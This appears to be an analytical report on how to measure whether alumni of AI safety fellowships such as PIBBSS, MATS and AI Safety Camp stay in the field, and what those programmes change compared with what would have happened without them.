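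People outside the organisation have also vouched for it, but their comments don't establish how many fellows stayed in the field either. Gavin Leech, who disclosed that he had volunteered on the admissions team, commented on the fundraising appeal that impressive newcomers to AI safety often turn out to have entered the field through PIBBSS. This is some evidence, because he was describing people he had met rather than a list from the organisers, but he met them in AI safety, where he could not meet the fellows who had left. Kidd praised the programme's record of recruiting experienced academics, though the three he named are compatible with almost any retention rate among some 50 fellows: Shai, the law professor Gabriel Weil, and Martín Soto, who worked on decision theory in 2023.

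The three retrospectives do not identify any fellow as having left AI safety. Even if ten or 20 of the 50 had returned to their old work, that would not be a criticism of the programme. The organisers may have left out any who left to protect their privacy, a reason they gave for omitting some details in 2022, but they could still have published the number. It may be in the internal report on 2023, or in the fuller versions that PIBBSS offered to evaluators in 2022 and to funders in 2024, so a funder should ask for those before starting a new survey.

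## Collecting outcomes by survey and by public profile

A researcher can place a fellow in one of the eight destinations by using a questionnaire or interview, or by searching staff pages, publication lists and self-reported career histories on LinkedIn. Surveys tend to miss alumni who have left the field, while public profiles give job titles but seldom describe the work.

### How each method errs

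Only alumni can explain how they divide their week or whether their current project is about safety. But survey answers probably come disproportionately from people who stayed in the field, since those who left have less reason to reply. Alumni with demanding new jobs in AI safety may also ignore the survey, which would bias the results the other way. In Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which the camp's organisers commissioned, Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin note that surveys tend to attract both very positive and very negative responses. Respondents also decide for themselves what counts as safety work.

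A public search also reaches people who never answer emails. Career histories usually give dates for each job, so a researcher can work out where somebody was one year after a fellowship, even long afterwards. However, job titles don't always show whether someone works on alignment. One respondent to a MATS survey was about to join Anthropic as a Member of Technical Staff, to work on model organisms (AI models that researchers deliberately give a fault in order to study it). That is alignment research, but Anthropic gives the same title to engineers who don't work on safety, so the title alone would not have identified it.

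Titles are even less help with alumni of cross-disciplinary programmes. An assistant professor of law has the same title whether or not she writes about AI liability. Another MATS respondent was a postdoc on topics unrelated to alignment who kept thinking about alignment in their spare time, which no staff page would show. Publications show what the work is about, but they appear months or years after it, and people who run programmes or advise ministers may not publish at all.

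Public information also goes out of date. A mid-2026 copy of the MATS home page lists one alumnus under a research organisation's name, but the biography beneath describes him as an independent researcher, so one of the two is probably old. If a programme's own home page can be out of date, the profile of someone who has lost interest in the field may be years behind.

### The MATS survey of 2024

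The most detailed published survey of alumni comes from MATS, which in early to mid 2024 asked people from its first four programmes, held between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, what they had done since. It received 72 answers, a response rate of 46%. Of these respondents, 49% described their current work as working or interning on AI alignment or control (limiting the harm an AI system can do even if its aims are wrong). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently, bringing the total to 78%, or 56 people. One respondent worked on AI capabilities.

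The independent researchers are harder to interpret, since some of them may have been between jobs. One description that MATS published as representative came from someone who was working on an AI Safety Camp project and had just finished an introductory fellowship elsewhere. A person in that position is still interested in the field but may not have found a job in it.

MATS also asked about jobs and publications. Since the programme, 54% of respondents had applied for a job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer, but that is a share of a smaller group, not of all alumni. Some 68% had published alignment research during or since MATS, most commonly as a LessWrong post. That figure includes anyone who published once and then left the field.

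Alumni answered the survey at different intervals after their programmes, less than a year for the summer 2023 programme and about two years for the first. Respondents were also more junior than PIBBSS fellows. Their highest degree was a bachelor's for 40%, a master's for another 40%, and a doctorate for only 20%. Recent graduates have no department to go back to, so even a perfectly accurate MATS figure would not predict what a postdoc in biology does after a similar summer.

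### What the silent alumni could change

If 72 people are 46% of those asked, MATS surveyed about 157 people (155 to 158, allowing for rounding), and about 85 didn't answer. The formula from the earlier section on definitions then gives the widest possible range for retention, from 56 ÷ 157, or 36%, if none of the 85 stayed, to (56 + 85) ÷ 157, or 90%, if all of them did.

Neither extreme is likely, so the table also shows two cases in between.

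| Assumption about the 85 silent alumni | Stayed, out of 157 | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| None stayed | 56 | 36% |
| They were half as likely to stay as respondents | 89 | 57% |
| They were as likely to stay as respondents | 122 | 78% |
| All stayed | 141 | 90% |

A majority of all alumni were still doing alignment research if at least 23 (27%) of the 85 who didn't answer the survey were. That seems very likely for people who had chosen a full-time alignment fellowship one or two years before. If staying means working or interning at an organisation, however, only 35 respondents count, and the share of alumni who stayed could be anywhere from 22% to 76%. Concluding that a majority stayed would then require more optimistic guesses about the non-respondents.

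In a correction to its report, MATS mentioned that several alumni of these cohorts had answered in September 2024 or later, after it had closed the data. MATS could have used these answers to check the 78%, because people who answer only after many months are probably more like those who never answer than prompt respondents are. If the late group had stayed less often, that would be a reason to adjust the 78% downwards.

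The AI Safety Camp assessment combined a survey with a public search. Twenty-four people answered the survey, about 10% of the 249 who had taken part in any camp. Of these, 17 (71%) worked in AI safety or had side projects in it. We can learn almost nothing from the survey about participants as a whole, because the rate among all of them could be anywhere between 7% and 97%, depending on what the other 225 were doing.

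To counter this bias, Arb Research also looked up 101 participants from the fourth, fifth and sixth camps. It chose these camps because they were long enough ago for later research to have appeared, and because all three were held online. Of the 101, 67 (66%) had written something related to AI or AI safety, including forum posts, and 48 (about 48%) had a publication in one of these areas. Both figures are lower than the survey's 71%, as one would expect if people who stayed in the field were keener to answer. The comparison is imperfect because the search covered only three camps, counted ordinary AI papers that may have nothing to do with safety, and missed anyone who worked in the field without publishing.

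### MATS's later figures

MATS knew that its survey was incomplete. In a comment under the 2024 report, it said it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, since this information was usually public. It does not seem to have published the resulting list, but its recruitment material has since included a figure of 80%.

In its call for the ninth round, MATS wrote that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. Excluding later graduates was sensible because they had not had time to settle. In its call for summer 2026, MATS counted 446 fellows and wrote that about 80% of alumni worked directly in AI safety or security, without a cut-off date. By mid-2026, MATS reported over 527 researchers on its home page and again put the share in the field at 80%.

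The group has therefore grown while the percentage has stayed the same. MATS may have recounted each time and got the same result, or it may have applied the old figure to a larger group. Recent graduates complicate the figure further, because MATS offers a funded extension of 6 to 12 months and admits over 80% of fellows to it. If people on the extension count as working in the field, a figure that includes the latest cohorts partly measures how many fellows MATS is still paying.

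None of the three statements comes with a method, a date for the count or the number of alumni whom MATS could not trace. The 80% also measures something different from the 78% reported in 2024, which was the share of survey respondents doing alignment research. It covers the wider field of AI safety and security, apparently among alumni in general. If the 80% is right, the share doing alignment research must be lower, because the 80% includes alumni in governance, security and similar work.

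### Clay's dataset of nine fellowships

Christopher Clay made the broadest attempt to follow alumni by public profile, reviewing the LinkedIn profiles of 647 people who had attended at least one of nine fellowships in AI safety and governance. He chose programmes that he thought could lead directly to a job. MATS accounts for 218 of the profiles, the Centre for the Governance of AI for 118 and PIBBSS for 31.

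His main subject was how people move between fellowships. Of the 647, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship: 80 had done one before and 72 had done one after, so a few had done both. A second fellowship can look like retention when someone checks a few months later, but it is another temporary position. At the ERA fellowship, one of the nine, 20% of alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% at MATS.

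Of the 31 fellows in the PIBBSS row, eight (26%) did another fellowship, five before PIBBSS and three after. Those shares are close to the average for the nine programmes, and in a group this small one person changes a share by about 3 percentage points. There is therefore no reason here to think PIBBSS fellows move between programmes more or less than others do. The row also doesn't show how many stayed in the field, since most people who stay take a job or return to a university post rather than enter another fellowship.

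Clay estimated separately that about 80% of the alumni were still working in AI safety. He gave no figure for PIBBSS alone, and he warned readers to treat the estimate as a rough direction rather than a conclusion. He had produced it quickly, using AI tools to extract the data and his own judgement to decide who counted. When a reader asked how he had defined working in AI safety, he said he had no formal definition and had been "eyeballing it a bit".

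The sample may be a larger problem than the definition. Clay could find only alumni who mentioned the fellowship on LinkedIn, which he estimated was between a third and a half of them. Someone who has gone back to ecology may well leave a summer fellowship in AI safety off her profile because it means little to her readers. Some senior people in AI safety may also leave it off, which could partly offset the bias toward people who stayed. A reader who compared Clay's 218 MATS profiles with the 446 fellows in MATS's own total suspected that the missing half had more often left the field. The profiles also included people who were still in the middle of a fellowship. If they are part of the 80%, they were counted as staying before they had a chance to leave.

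Clay found between a third and a half of the total. If 80% of the people he found had stayed, the rate for everyone would be between 27% and 93%. That range is about as wide as the one for the MATS survey, although he had nine times as many people.

| Count | Definition of staying | Found or answered | Their retention | Range for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | Alignment research | 72 of about 157 | 78% | 36–90% |
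| Arb Research survey of AI Safety Camp | AI safety work, including side projects | 24 of 249 | 71% | 7–97% |
| Clay's LinkedIn profiles | AI safety work, by his own judgement | 647, a third to a half of the total | About 80% | 27–93% |

Clay found it encouraging that his result matched the one from MATS. The match is weaker support than it seems, because a third of his sample are MATS alumni and both counts probably rely on what people have put online. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of public information about hiring in the field, gives reasons for caution about both numbers. MATS is prestigious and may place its fellows better than other programmes can. According to the review, the true rate across such fellowships is unlikely to be much above 80% and could be lower for several reasons, especially for short or remote programmes. A programme that admits people without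 a strong prior commitment to AI safety may also keep fewer of them.

That last point applies especially to cross-disciplinary programmes, which look for people who have so far been committed to another subject. The uncertainty matters in practice because the same review expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to finish technical research fellowships in 2026 alone. The difference between 60% and 80% of them staying is 400 to 500 researchers.

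### What a small cohort allows

Suppose a programme traces all 20 of its fellows and finds that 12 stayed. Retention in that cohort is exactly 60%. (PIBBSS's 12 of 20 for 2022 was an estimate of how many fellows the programme had made a significant difference to, not of retention.) But a funder usually wants to know what to expect from the next cohort, and 20 people are a very small sample for predicting that.

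The usual calculation treats the cohort as a random draw. Each fellow stays with the same unknown probability p, independently of the others. If p were 60%, the number staying out of 20 would still vary from one cohort to the next, much as 20 tosses of a coin seldom give exactly ten heads. The standard deviation of the observed share is √(p(1 − p) ÷ n), where n is the size of the cohort. We can then keep every value of p for which the observed 60% lies within 1.96 standard deviations:

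|0.60 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ 20)

Solving for p gives a range from about 39% to 78%. Ranges calculated this way contain the true value about 19 times in 20. So a programme that kept 12 of 20 fellows might normally keep fewer than half, or more than three quarters.

If nine of the next 20 fellows stayed, retention would fall from 60% to 45%, but the drop could easily be chance. Nine out of 20 is consistent with an underlying rate from 26% to 66%, which overlaps with most of the earlier range. Combining cohorts narrows the range slowly. PIBBSS's first three rounds had 50 fellows, and if 30 out of 50 stayed, the range would still be 46% to 72%. Narrowing it to 53–67% would take 120 out of 200.

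The range is probably too narrow, because real cohorts are not random draws. Organisers change the admission criteria between rounds. Fellows also influence one another, and two who start a project together may both stay because of it. One inspiring mentor may keep five people who would otherwise have left. Outcomes then vary more from round to round than the formula allows. Missing answers add further uncertainty.

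### A follow-up that combines both methods

A programme can avoid most of these problems with little effort if it starts before the fellows leave. In the last week, organisers can ask each fellow for a personal email address, since university accounts expire, and for permission to look up their public record later. They should ask anyone who drops out for the same things on the day that person leaves.

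The follow-up then covers everyone who started the programme, 12 and 36 months after it ends. For the PIBBSS fellowship both dates fall in the autumn. A good time to begin is October 2026, when the 2023 fellows will have just reached three years and the 2025 fellows one year. For dates that have already passed, such as one year after the 2022 round, a researcher can reconstruct fellows' positions from dated career histories.

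The public search comes first. Two people who don't work for the programme separately look up each alumnus, classify the person's destination using the written scheme, and note the source and its date. If they disagree, the definition probably needs tightening, and it helps to report how often they disagreed. Clay made these judgements alone, so nobody knows how many a second reader would have changed.

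Next, the researcher emails each alumnus with what the search found and asks for corrections. This is quicker for the alumnus than filling in a blank form, which matters most for people who have left the field, because they have the least reason to help. Four questions are enough: what their main work was in the past month, roughly what share of their time went on alignment or other AI safety work, who paid for it, and whether they have a recent paper, student or project in the area. The researcher relies on the alumnus's answer for what the work consists of and how much time it takes, and on the public record for the employer and the dates. If the two still conflict, the researcher puts the person in the row less flattering to the programme.

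Some people who won't reply to an email will agree to talk. MATS collected 16 answers to a survey at the end of its spring 2024 programme extension, then reached 18 people by survey and interview about five months later. A follow-up months after a programme can therefore reach at least as many people as a survey on its last day.

In a cohort of 20, the researcher should pursue everyone who is still missing. In a group as large as the one MATS surveyed, a better approach is to choose 20 of the 85 alumni who did not respond at random and try hard to trace all of them. If 10 of the 20 turned out to have stayed, the best estimate for the whole group would be (56 + 42.5) ÷ 157, or 63%. Allowing for chance in the choice of 20 would give a range of roughly 52–74%, less than half as wide as the 36–90% range without follow-up.

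Suppose 10 of the 20 fellows in the invented cohort from the earlier section answered the survey and eight of them had stayed, counting people who work in their home field but still do alignment work. Because the other 10 didn't answer, retention could be anything from 40% to 90%. A public search then finds seven of those 10, three of whom had stayed. That brings the total who stayed to 11 and, with three fellows still untraced, narrows the range to 55–70%.

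The published results should show how many people started, how many answered the survey, how many were found only through the public search, and how many could not be traced, along with the count for each destination. In a cohort of 12, a row with one person may identify them to anyone who knows the group. The programme should ask that person's permission before publishing, or combine two cohorts.

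An outsider could begin the same work now on PIBBSS's first 50 fellows, whose names are public. Clay considers requests for his dataset case by case because it contains personal information. A researcher could start the search of public profiles with the 31 PIBBSS fellows in it. The remaining fellows would deserve the most effort, because they include the ones who don't mention the programme on LinkedIn.

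## Working out what the programme itself changed

Suppose a researcher traces all of PIBBSS's first 50 fellows and finds 30 of them still working in AI safety. Some of those 30 would probably be there even if PIBBSS had never existed. They might have joined another fellowship, or simply applied for a job in the field. What the programme changed is the difference between what its fellows did and what the same people would have done without it, which evaluators call the counterfactual:

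E = R − C

E is the programme's effect and R is the retention rate. C is the share of the same group who would have been doing the same kind of work on the same date without the programme. A researcher with enough patience can measure R. Nobody can observe C, so every estimate of E depends on judgement or on a comparison with other people.

### People who were already on their way

Programmes usually try to admit people who will do well in the field, and those are often people who would have entered it anyway. For its summer 2026 round, MATS received about 2,200 applications and made about 120 offers. On the track for experimental research, half of an applicant's score was for research skills. MATS multiplied that half by 0.85 if the applicant's experience was in an area adjacent to the project, and by 0.6 if it was distant. A biologist with excellent research skills could therefore lose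 a fifth of the highest possible score. This is a sensible way to find people who can be productive within three months, but it favours those whose experience is already closest to alignment research.

Many fellows are also highly motivated before they start. In the 2024 MATS survey, 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. Someone willing to do months of unpaid full-time research would probably have found another way into alignment research, though perhaps more slowly.

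A cross-disciplinary programme looks for people further away. Fewer of them would have come to alignment by themselves, so C should be lower, and a programme with a poor retention rate may have changed more careers than one with an excellent rate. Both rows of this table are invented, with 20 fellows in each programme:

| Invented programme | Stayed | Would have come anyway | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
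| Recruits from computer science | 16 (80%) | 13 (65%) | 3 people (15 points) |
| Recruits from distant fields | 9 (45%) | 2 (10%) | 7 people (35 points) |

If each fellow cost $30,000, which is PIBBSS's rough figure for its own fellows, the first programme would have spent $200,000 for each person it added to the field and the second about $86,000. A funder who looked only at retention would still choose the first.

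Real programmes may not look like this. An ecologist who would never have worked on alignment, and who goes back to ecology after the summer, adds nothing to R or C. If most distant recruits do that, the effect is as small as the retention rate suggests. Also, not everyone with a distant degree has a low chance of entering the field without a programme. Applicants to PIBBSS had at least heard of it and thought it worth a summer, and some may have been reading about AI risk for years. The chance of entering without a programme has probably risen over time, too. The 2022 fellows applied before ChatGPT came out, whereas a physicist in 2026 can easily learn without a fellowship that AI might be dangerous. Even if PIBBSS was right that it made a significant difference to 12 of its first 20 fellows, similar recruits might now come without it.

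### BlueDot's 2022 course

BlueDot Impact has published one of the few follow-ups that include a count of who was already in the field. Its 2022 alignment course offered places to 342 of its 450 applicants. BlueDot estimated from CVs, LinkedIn profiles and application forms that 18 of the 342 (5%) were already working on AI safety. About two years later, it searched for all 342 online and sent out a survey, and concluded that 123 (36%) were working on AI safety more or less full time.

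The net gain is 105 people, or 31% of everyone BlueDot offered a place. But 85 of these had written in their applications that they wanted to work in AI safety, and had tentative plans for getting there. The other 20, or 6%, had shown no interest in such a career. BlueDot believed that most of the 20 would not be in the field without the course, and that the course had helped the 85 find good roles sooner and do better in them.

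Whether the effect was 6% or 31% therefore depends on whether the 85 are counted. Counting them all assumes that none would have carried out their plans without the course, which is very hard to believe. Leaving them all out is too strict, since plenty of people announce a change of career and never make it. The course may not be responsible for all of the 20 either. Some had done no career planning at all, which is different from having planned to do something else, and all of them had chosen to apply for a course on AI alignment. The course cost about £150,000 in total, or about £1,400 per additional person if there were 105 of them and £7,500 if there were 20.

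Counting years of work instead of people gives the course some credit for the 85 without treating them as new recruits. Suppose each of the 20 stays in AI safety for five years and would otherwise have spent none there. The course then added 100 years of work. If the other 85 would all have arrived anyway, but six months later, it added another 42.5. The two contributions are equal if the 85 would otherwise have arrived about 14 months later.

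That would be a large acceleration for a part-time reading course. MATS is far more intensive, and in its 2024 survey only 10% of alumni said it had brought a publication forward by more than six months, while 14% said by one to six months. These answers are about papers rather than careers, but they suggest that when programmes speed people up, it is usually by a matter of months.

BlueDot also turned down 108 applicants in 2022, and could have looked them up in the same way. If a fifth of them had been working on AI safety two years later, the course could not have been credited with the whole rise from 5% to 36%. The rejected applicants were presumably weaker candidates on the whole, so the comparison would have been imperfect but still useful.

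BlueDot has since told prospective students on its website that 25% of graduates find "impactful roles" within six months. The figure doesn't show how many would have found one anyway, and it excludes people who didn't complete a course. The older follow-up is more useful to a funder, although its author was also writing about their own programme.

### Arb Research's assessment of AI Safety Camp

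AI Safety Camp's organisers commissioned an assessment from Arb Research, which mainly estimated how many researchers the camp had added to the field. Among the 101 participants whose careers it had looked up, Arb found 21 who had published nothing on AI or AI safety before the camp and at least one thing afterwards, not counting the camp project or any follow-up to it. It then removed those with earlier research experience in AI or a related field, reasoning that they were probably heading for AI safety already, and eight remained.

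It also surveyed participants, and 24 answered. Four of them said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight called it a nudge in a direction they were already taking. If the camp was pivotal for none of the 225 people who didn't answer, it was pivotal for 1.6% of all participants.

The last column below applies the organisers' proposed budget, $60,000 to $300,000 a year for roughly 100 participants, to each of the three counts.

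| Who counts as a new researcher | Share | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| First publication on AI or AI safety came after the camp | 21 of 101 (21%) | $3,000–14,000 |
| The same, without earlier research in AI or a related field | 8 of 101 (8%) | $8,000–38,000 |
| Called the camp pivotal, with silent participants counted as unaffected | 4 of 249 (1.6%) | $37,000–187,000 |

Arb Research thought the middle count the most reasonable, and estimated with 70% confidence that future camps would turn 5–10% of participants into researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field. Its headline cost was $12,000–30,000 per researcher, which pairs the low budget with the low rate and the high budget with the high rate. The full range from its inputs is $6,000–60,000. For comparison, it found that the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people working on AI safety, was paying about $53,000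 a year for someone to build their skills.

By the method used earlier for small cohorts, the middle count of eight out of 101 is consistent with an underlying rate anywhere from 4% to 15%. A larger problem is that the evaluators had no comparison group of people who had not attended the camp. A student with no publications will quite often have one three years later, whatever they did in between. Arb Research acknowledged that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, and that some who seemed to change direction may not have needed the camp to do so.

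The same test would work badly for a cross-disciplinary programme. At AI Safety Camp, where many participants have a background in AI, removing those people leaves a plausible group of converts. At PIBBSS, the test would remove almost none of the neuroscientists or law professors, even those who had been planning to move into alignment for years. The evaluator would have to know what each fellow had been reading and planning, as well as what they had published.

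AI Safety Camp's organisers quoted the $12,000–30,000 estimate in an appeal for money to keep the camp going, and several commenters disputed the assessment. One objected that the organisers had commissioned it themselves. An organiser replied that they had asked for an honest evaluation, wanted to test their own beliefs, and were unlikely to hire the firm again. Another commenter answered that people rarely publish strong criticism of those who pay them, even for a single job. The other organiser agreed that readers should treat the report with some scepticism, but added that Gavin Leech, the firm's co-founder, had deliberately stood back and that Sam Holton, who had no connection with the camp, had led the work. Leech had good reason to stand back, since the assessment presents him as typical of the researchers the camp produced.

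The objection is fair, but the evaluators published the 1.6% figure, which anyone trying to please the client would have left out. A friendly attitude could have influenced their decision to prefer 7.9%, though readers can use another row of the table.

Another criticism was that Arb Research had counted researchers when it should have estimated the value of their research, because a few people produce most of that value. One organiser agreed that this mattered and said the firm would interview the camp's most successful alumni. One alumnus, who had given the camp €5,000, wrote that without it there was a good chance he would never have become an AI safety researcher. He is probably a good judge of his own case, but outstanding people also have the most other ways into the field, so it is hardest to know what they would have done without the camp.

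Another commenter had assessed a later camp for the Long-Term Future Fund and recommended against funding it. He thought its project leads were markedly weaker than in earlier years, so the record of earlier camps was a poor guide. The same caution applies to PIBBSS, which has changed its location and the seniority and disciplines of its fellows since 2022. Even a perfect estimate of its effect on the first cohort might not hold for the fellows about to start in Cape Town.

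### Ways to estimate the counterfactual

The easiest method is to ask applicants about their plans, as BlueDot did, but people applying to an alignment programme have an incentive to sound committed. An evaluator who believes them will set C too high and make the programme look less effective than it was. A programme can reduce this problem by asking again after it has sent out its decisions, when the answer no longer affects anyone's chances. It is useful to ask how likely the person thinks they are to be working on AI safety in two years if they don't do the fellowship. The programme should also ask rejected applicants, because their later careers will show how often such predictions come true.

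Asking people afterwards what the programme changed is less reliable. In the 2024 MATS survey, 78% of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme, but those answers could mean anything from a faint doubt to near certainty. Alumni may also overstate a fellowship's effect because they enjoyed it, or understate it because they prefer to credit themselves for their later success.

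A stronger method is to compare fellows with people who almost became fellows. Committees can seldom confidently distinguish the last person they admit from the first they turn away, so the two should have had similar prospects. Sciepura, Wall and Linos, in *Getting Your Foot in the Door*, did something close to this for four American fellowships that bring people into public service. Using career data from public professional profiles, they compared fellows with finalists who had not become fellows, among 2,141 applicants from 17 cohorts. They measured how much each group's rate of government employment changed from before the fellowship to after it, then subtracted the finalists' change from the fellows'. This removes any lasting difference between the groups, such as one always having been more interested in government, but not a difference that emerged just as they applied.

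Fellows were 30 percentage points more likely than finalists to hold a government job in the year after the fellowship. The gap later shrank but was still significant eight years after the fellowship began. Finalists more often worked in education, professional services or other private companies, according to *How do public service fellowship programs impact fellows' career trajectories?*, a summary of the study by The People Lab, a research group at Harvard. An alignment fellowship might have a smaller effect, because the public service fellowships offer a way around slow and complicated government hiring, while PIBBSS has no jobs to offer at the end of the summer. But the study shows that evaluators can follow rejected applicants for years without surveying them.

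AI safety fellowships have the names and applications of the people they reject, but none of the larger ones seems to have published a comparison of them with the people it admitted. The main obstacle for PIBBSS is that mentors have the final say, so no single score separates admitted applicants from rejected ones. Before decisions go out, each mentor could instead name the applicant they would have taken next. For past rounds, the organisers could try to reconstruct these names from their records. They should also ask applicants for permission to follow their careers, because applying for a fellowship does not mean agreeing to take part in a study.

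Matching each of the first 50 fellows with one near miss would give two groups of 50. If about half of each group stayed, their retention rates could easily differ by up to 20 percentage points by chance. A true effect of 30 points, like the one in public service, would probably be visible, but an effect of 15 points would not. With a single cohort of 20, even a 30-point gap could be due to chance.

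In the summer 2026 round of MATS, 569 of the roughly 2,200 applicants (26%) had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*. Some applicants who narrowly miss a place will therefore do the programme a year later, and others will join a similar one. If the evaluator leaves them in the comparison group, as is usual, the gap between participants and that group measures what a place in that particular round added beyond the other options available. Funders often need to know this, but it will understate the difference from a world without any such programmes.

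Comparing fellows with narrowly rejected applicants also mainly measures the programme's effect on the last people admitted. A programme that hopes for a few exceptional fellows might change very little for its marginal recruits and a great deal for its best. It could equally change more for the marginal recruits, since the best applicants have the most alternatives. The comparison can't settle this, because the strongest fellows have no counterpart among the rejected.

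Choosing participants at random avoids the need to find similar people to compare them with, because the two groups then differ only by chance. Animal Advocacy Careers, a charity that advises people on careers helping animals, tried this with a one-hour advice call and a nine-week online course. It invited 68 of 134 applicants to the call and 161 of 321 to the course, and told the rest that it couldn't help them, according to its *Evidence from two studies of EA careers advice interventions* (EA stands for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources). Six months later, the invited applicants generally scored better on measures such as career plans. However, the number of people who didn't answer the final survey differed between the two groups, so the people being compared were no longer a random split. When another research organisation reanalysed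 the data, the effects seemed similar in size but none was statistically significant.

Animal Advocacy Careers also checked LinkedIn, which avoids the problem of missing answers. The results looked promising, but it checked only 7.5 to 13 months after people applied, which is probably too soon for most of them to have changed jobs.

Few fellowships would agree to choose between their best applicants by lottery, and unpaid mentors may refuse. Staggered admission is easier to accept because everyone gets a place and the lottery decides only who goes first. PIBBSS now has a summer and a winter round, so it could try this with applicants who are free for either. The waiting group can serve as a comparison only until its own fellowship starts, about five months after the summer group began. Even if it waited a full year, the comparison would end nine months after the first group had finished.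 Staggering can therefore show whether a fellowship changes people's plans or gets them into the field sooner, but not whether they are still there three years later.

All of these comparisons are weakened by the fact that fellows and rejected applicants may compete for the same jobs. When MATS asked alumni in 2025 what had helped them, 32 named better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV can get a fellow a job that a narrowly rejected applicant would otherwise have got. The evaluator then counts one more fellow and one fewer rejected applicant working in the field, although the field has gained nobody. This may matter less for recruits from distant disciplines, if they bring skills that few other candidates have. To find out, the evaluator would have to ask employers who their second choice was.

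## Alumni who return to their home field, and those who connect it with alignment

Alumni who return to a university department don't hold alignment jobs, and it is hard to tell whether they still contribute to the field, because their title, employer and most of their duties may be the same as before the fellowship. They may have stopped thinking about AI within a month, or they may have a doctoral student working on it. Those who still exchange people, problems or results with alignment researchers are bridges, and the rest have only returned to their home field.

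### A test for a bridge

The test below separates the two home-field rows in the scheme of destinations, and anyone can apply it using public records. Alumni who work mainly in their home field count as bridges if at least one entry in the middle column was true of them in the past year. Otherwise, they count as having returned.

| Evidence | Counts | Doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | A new paper on alignment or another AI safety problem | The write-up of the fellowship project, or a paper that mentions AI risk in passing |
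| Teaching | A student whose project is on such a problem, or a course on it that has run | An offer to supervise, or one guest lecture |
| Events | A workshop that the alumnus helped to organise and that brought the two fields together | A workshop that the alumnus only attended |
| Joint work | A paper, grant or piece of software with an alignment researcher, begun since the programme | Occasional emails with the old mentor |

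The exclusions matter most in the first two years. A journal can take more than a year to publish a paper, so work from one summer may still be appearing long after its author has lost interest. Mathematicians and philosophers publish especially slowly, so for them it is fairer to use the date a draft first appeared. The test ignores the research interests listed in a person's biography, since they are easy to add and people seldom remove them.

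### Three cases from the PIBBSS fellowship

Gabriel Weil was already at Touro Law in New York State when he became a PIBBSS fellow in 2023. His project was on tort law, which lets injured people sue whoever injured them. Under the ordinary rule of negligence, they have to show that an AI developer was careless, which is difficult when experts disagree about what careful development involves. Under strict liability, the developer has to pay even if it was careful.

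Some disasters would still be too large for any company to pay for. Suppose a company worth $10 billion releases a system with a one in 1,000 chance of doing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is $10 million, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that on prevention. Weil proposed punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. If the system causes a smaller accident that could easily have become a disaster, the court could add a sum for the larger risk while the developer is still able to pay.

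Nora and Dusan described Weil as a law professor who transitioned "to AI alignment". "AI safety" would be more accurate, because liability is a form of governance, and Weil did not leave law. ERA's *2024 Mentors* lists him as teaching torts and a course on law and artificial intelligence at Touro, and as supervising for the ERA fellowship, an AI safety programme. Because of the mentoring, he counts as a bridge between law and AI safety in 2024. The course is weaker evidence, because he joined Touro in 2022 and may have taught it before he came to PIBBSS. His main interests also included climate change, so AI took only part of his research time. To classify him in October 2026, an evaluator would need a paper, student or mentoring post from the past year.

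Yevgeny Liokumovich, the Toronto mathematician from the 2024 round, worked on singular learning theory, which the statistician Sumio Watanabe developed. One way to score a statistical model is by its free energy, which is lower when the model as a whole accounts better for the data. With a large number of data points, n, it is roughly

F ≈ nL + λ log n + smaller terms

L is the average error at the model's best setting, and λ measures how complex the model effectively is. In a simple model, such as a straight line through points, λ is half the number of adjustable parameters. In a neural network, many settings produce the same behaviour, so λ is less than half the number of parameters and the network is simpler than its size suggests. Liokumovich derived some of the smaller terms, including the constant. He also extended the Jeffreys prior, a standard way of spreading one's initial belief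 over a model's settings, to models of this kind, where the usual formula doesn't work.

Researchers in developmental interpretability use singular learning theory to look for abrupt changes in a network during training. The work therefore suits a mathematician who wants to stay in a mathematics department, and PIBBSS thought Liokumovich might not have taken it up without the fellowship. Two years have passed since he planned to do joint work and supervise doctoral students, and a joint paper or a student would make him one of those who connect mathematics with alignment. A new solo paper on the theory would be harder to judge, because the theory is also a branch of statistics and someone could work on it without any interest in AI safety.

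The other case is an alignment workshop at ALife, the main conference for researchers in artificial life, who build software, robots or chemical systems that behave like living things. Nora and Dusan report that PIBBSS co-organised the workshop, that an alumnus was among its leaders, and that it led to "a host of promising connections". The workshop passes the test for that year. Its longer effect depends on what came of the connections, and Nora and Dusan don't name any of them. A second workshop organised by the artificial life researchers themselves would be good evidence of a lasting effect, since PIBBSS's staff would no longer be doing the work.

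PIBBSS chose these cases, so they are very weak evidence of how common bridges are. If each of its first 50 fellows had a one in ten chance of becoming a bridge, PIBBSS would have had an 89% chance of at least three to write about. If each had a one in two chance, at least three would have been practically certain. Readers therefore can't tell from three good cases which rate is closer to the truth. At most, the cases establish a minimum of three out of 50, or 6%, if Liokumovich's plans worked out.

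### What a bridge is worth

PIBBSS and CAIS both set out to connect alignment with other disciplines, so alumni who return to their home field and connect it with alignment are successes by the programmes' own standards. They also cost the programmes little. Suppose a law professor spends a tenth of her time on AI safety for five years after her fellowship, and would otherwise have spent none. That adds half a year of work, which her university pays for. At PIBBSS's rough figure of $30,000 per fellow, a full year of such work costs the programme $60,000, compared with about $100,000 for a year of an affiliate's time.

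A scientist who stays in the laboratory also keeps up with the science she was recruited for. She can help alignment researchers at universities, who may have few colleagues in the field. One mentor in the 2023 round valued having two fellows to discuss ideas with because the mentor's university had "plenty of smart people, but almost none of them do AI alignment". An alumnus in a nearby department would be useful to such a researcher long after the summer.

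Fellows lose their price advantage over affiliates if fewer than 60% of them become bridges of this kind and the rest contribute nothing. Nobody knows what share become bridges. An affiliate's year may also be worth more than the same number of hours spread over five years of spare afternoons, because difficult research problems usually need sustained attention.

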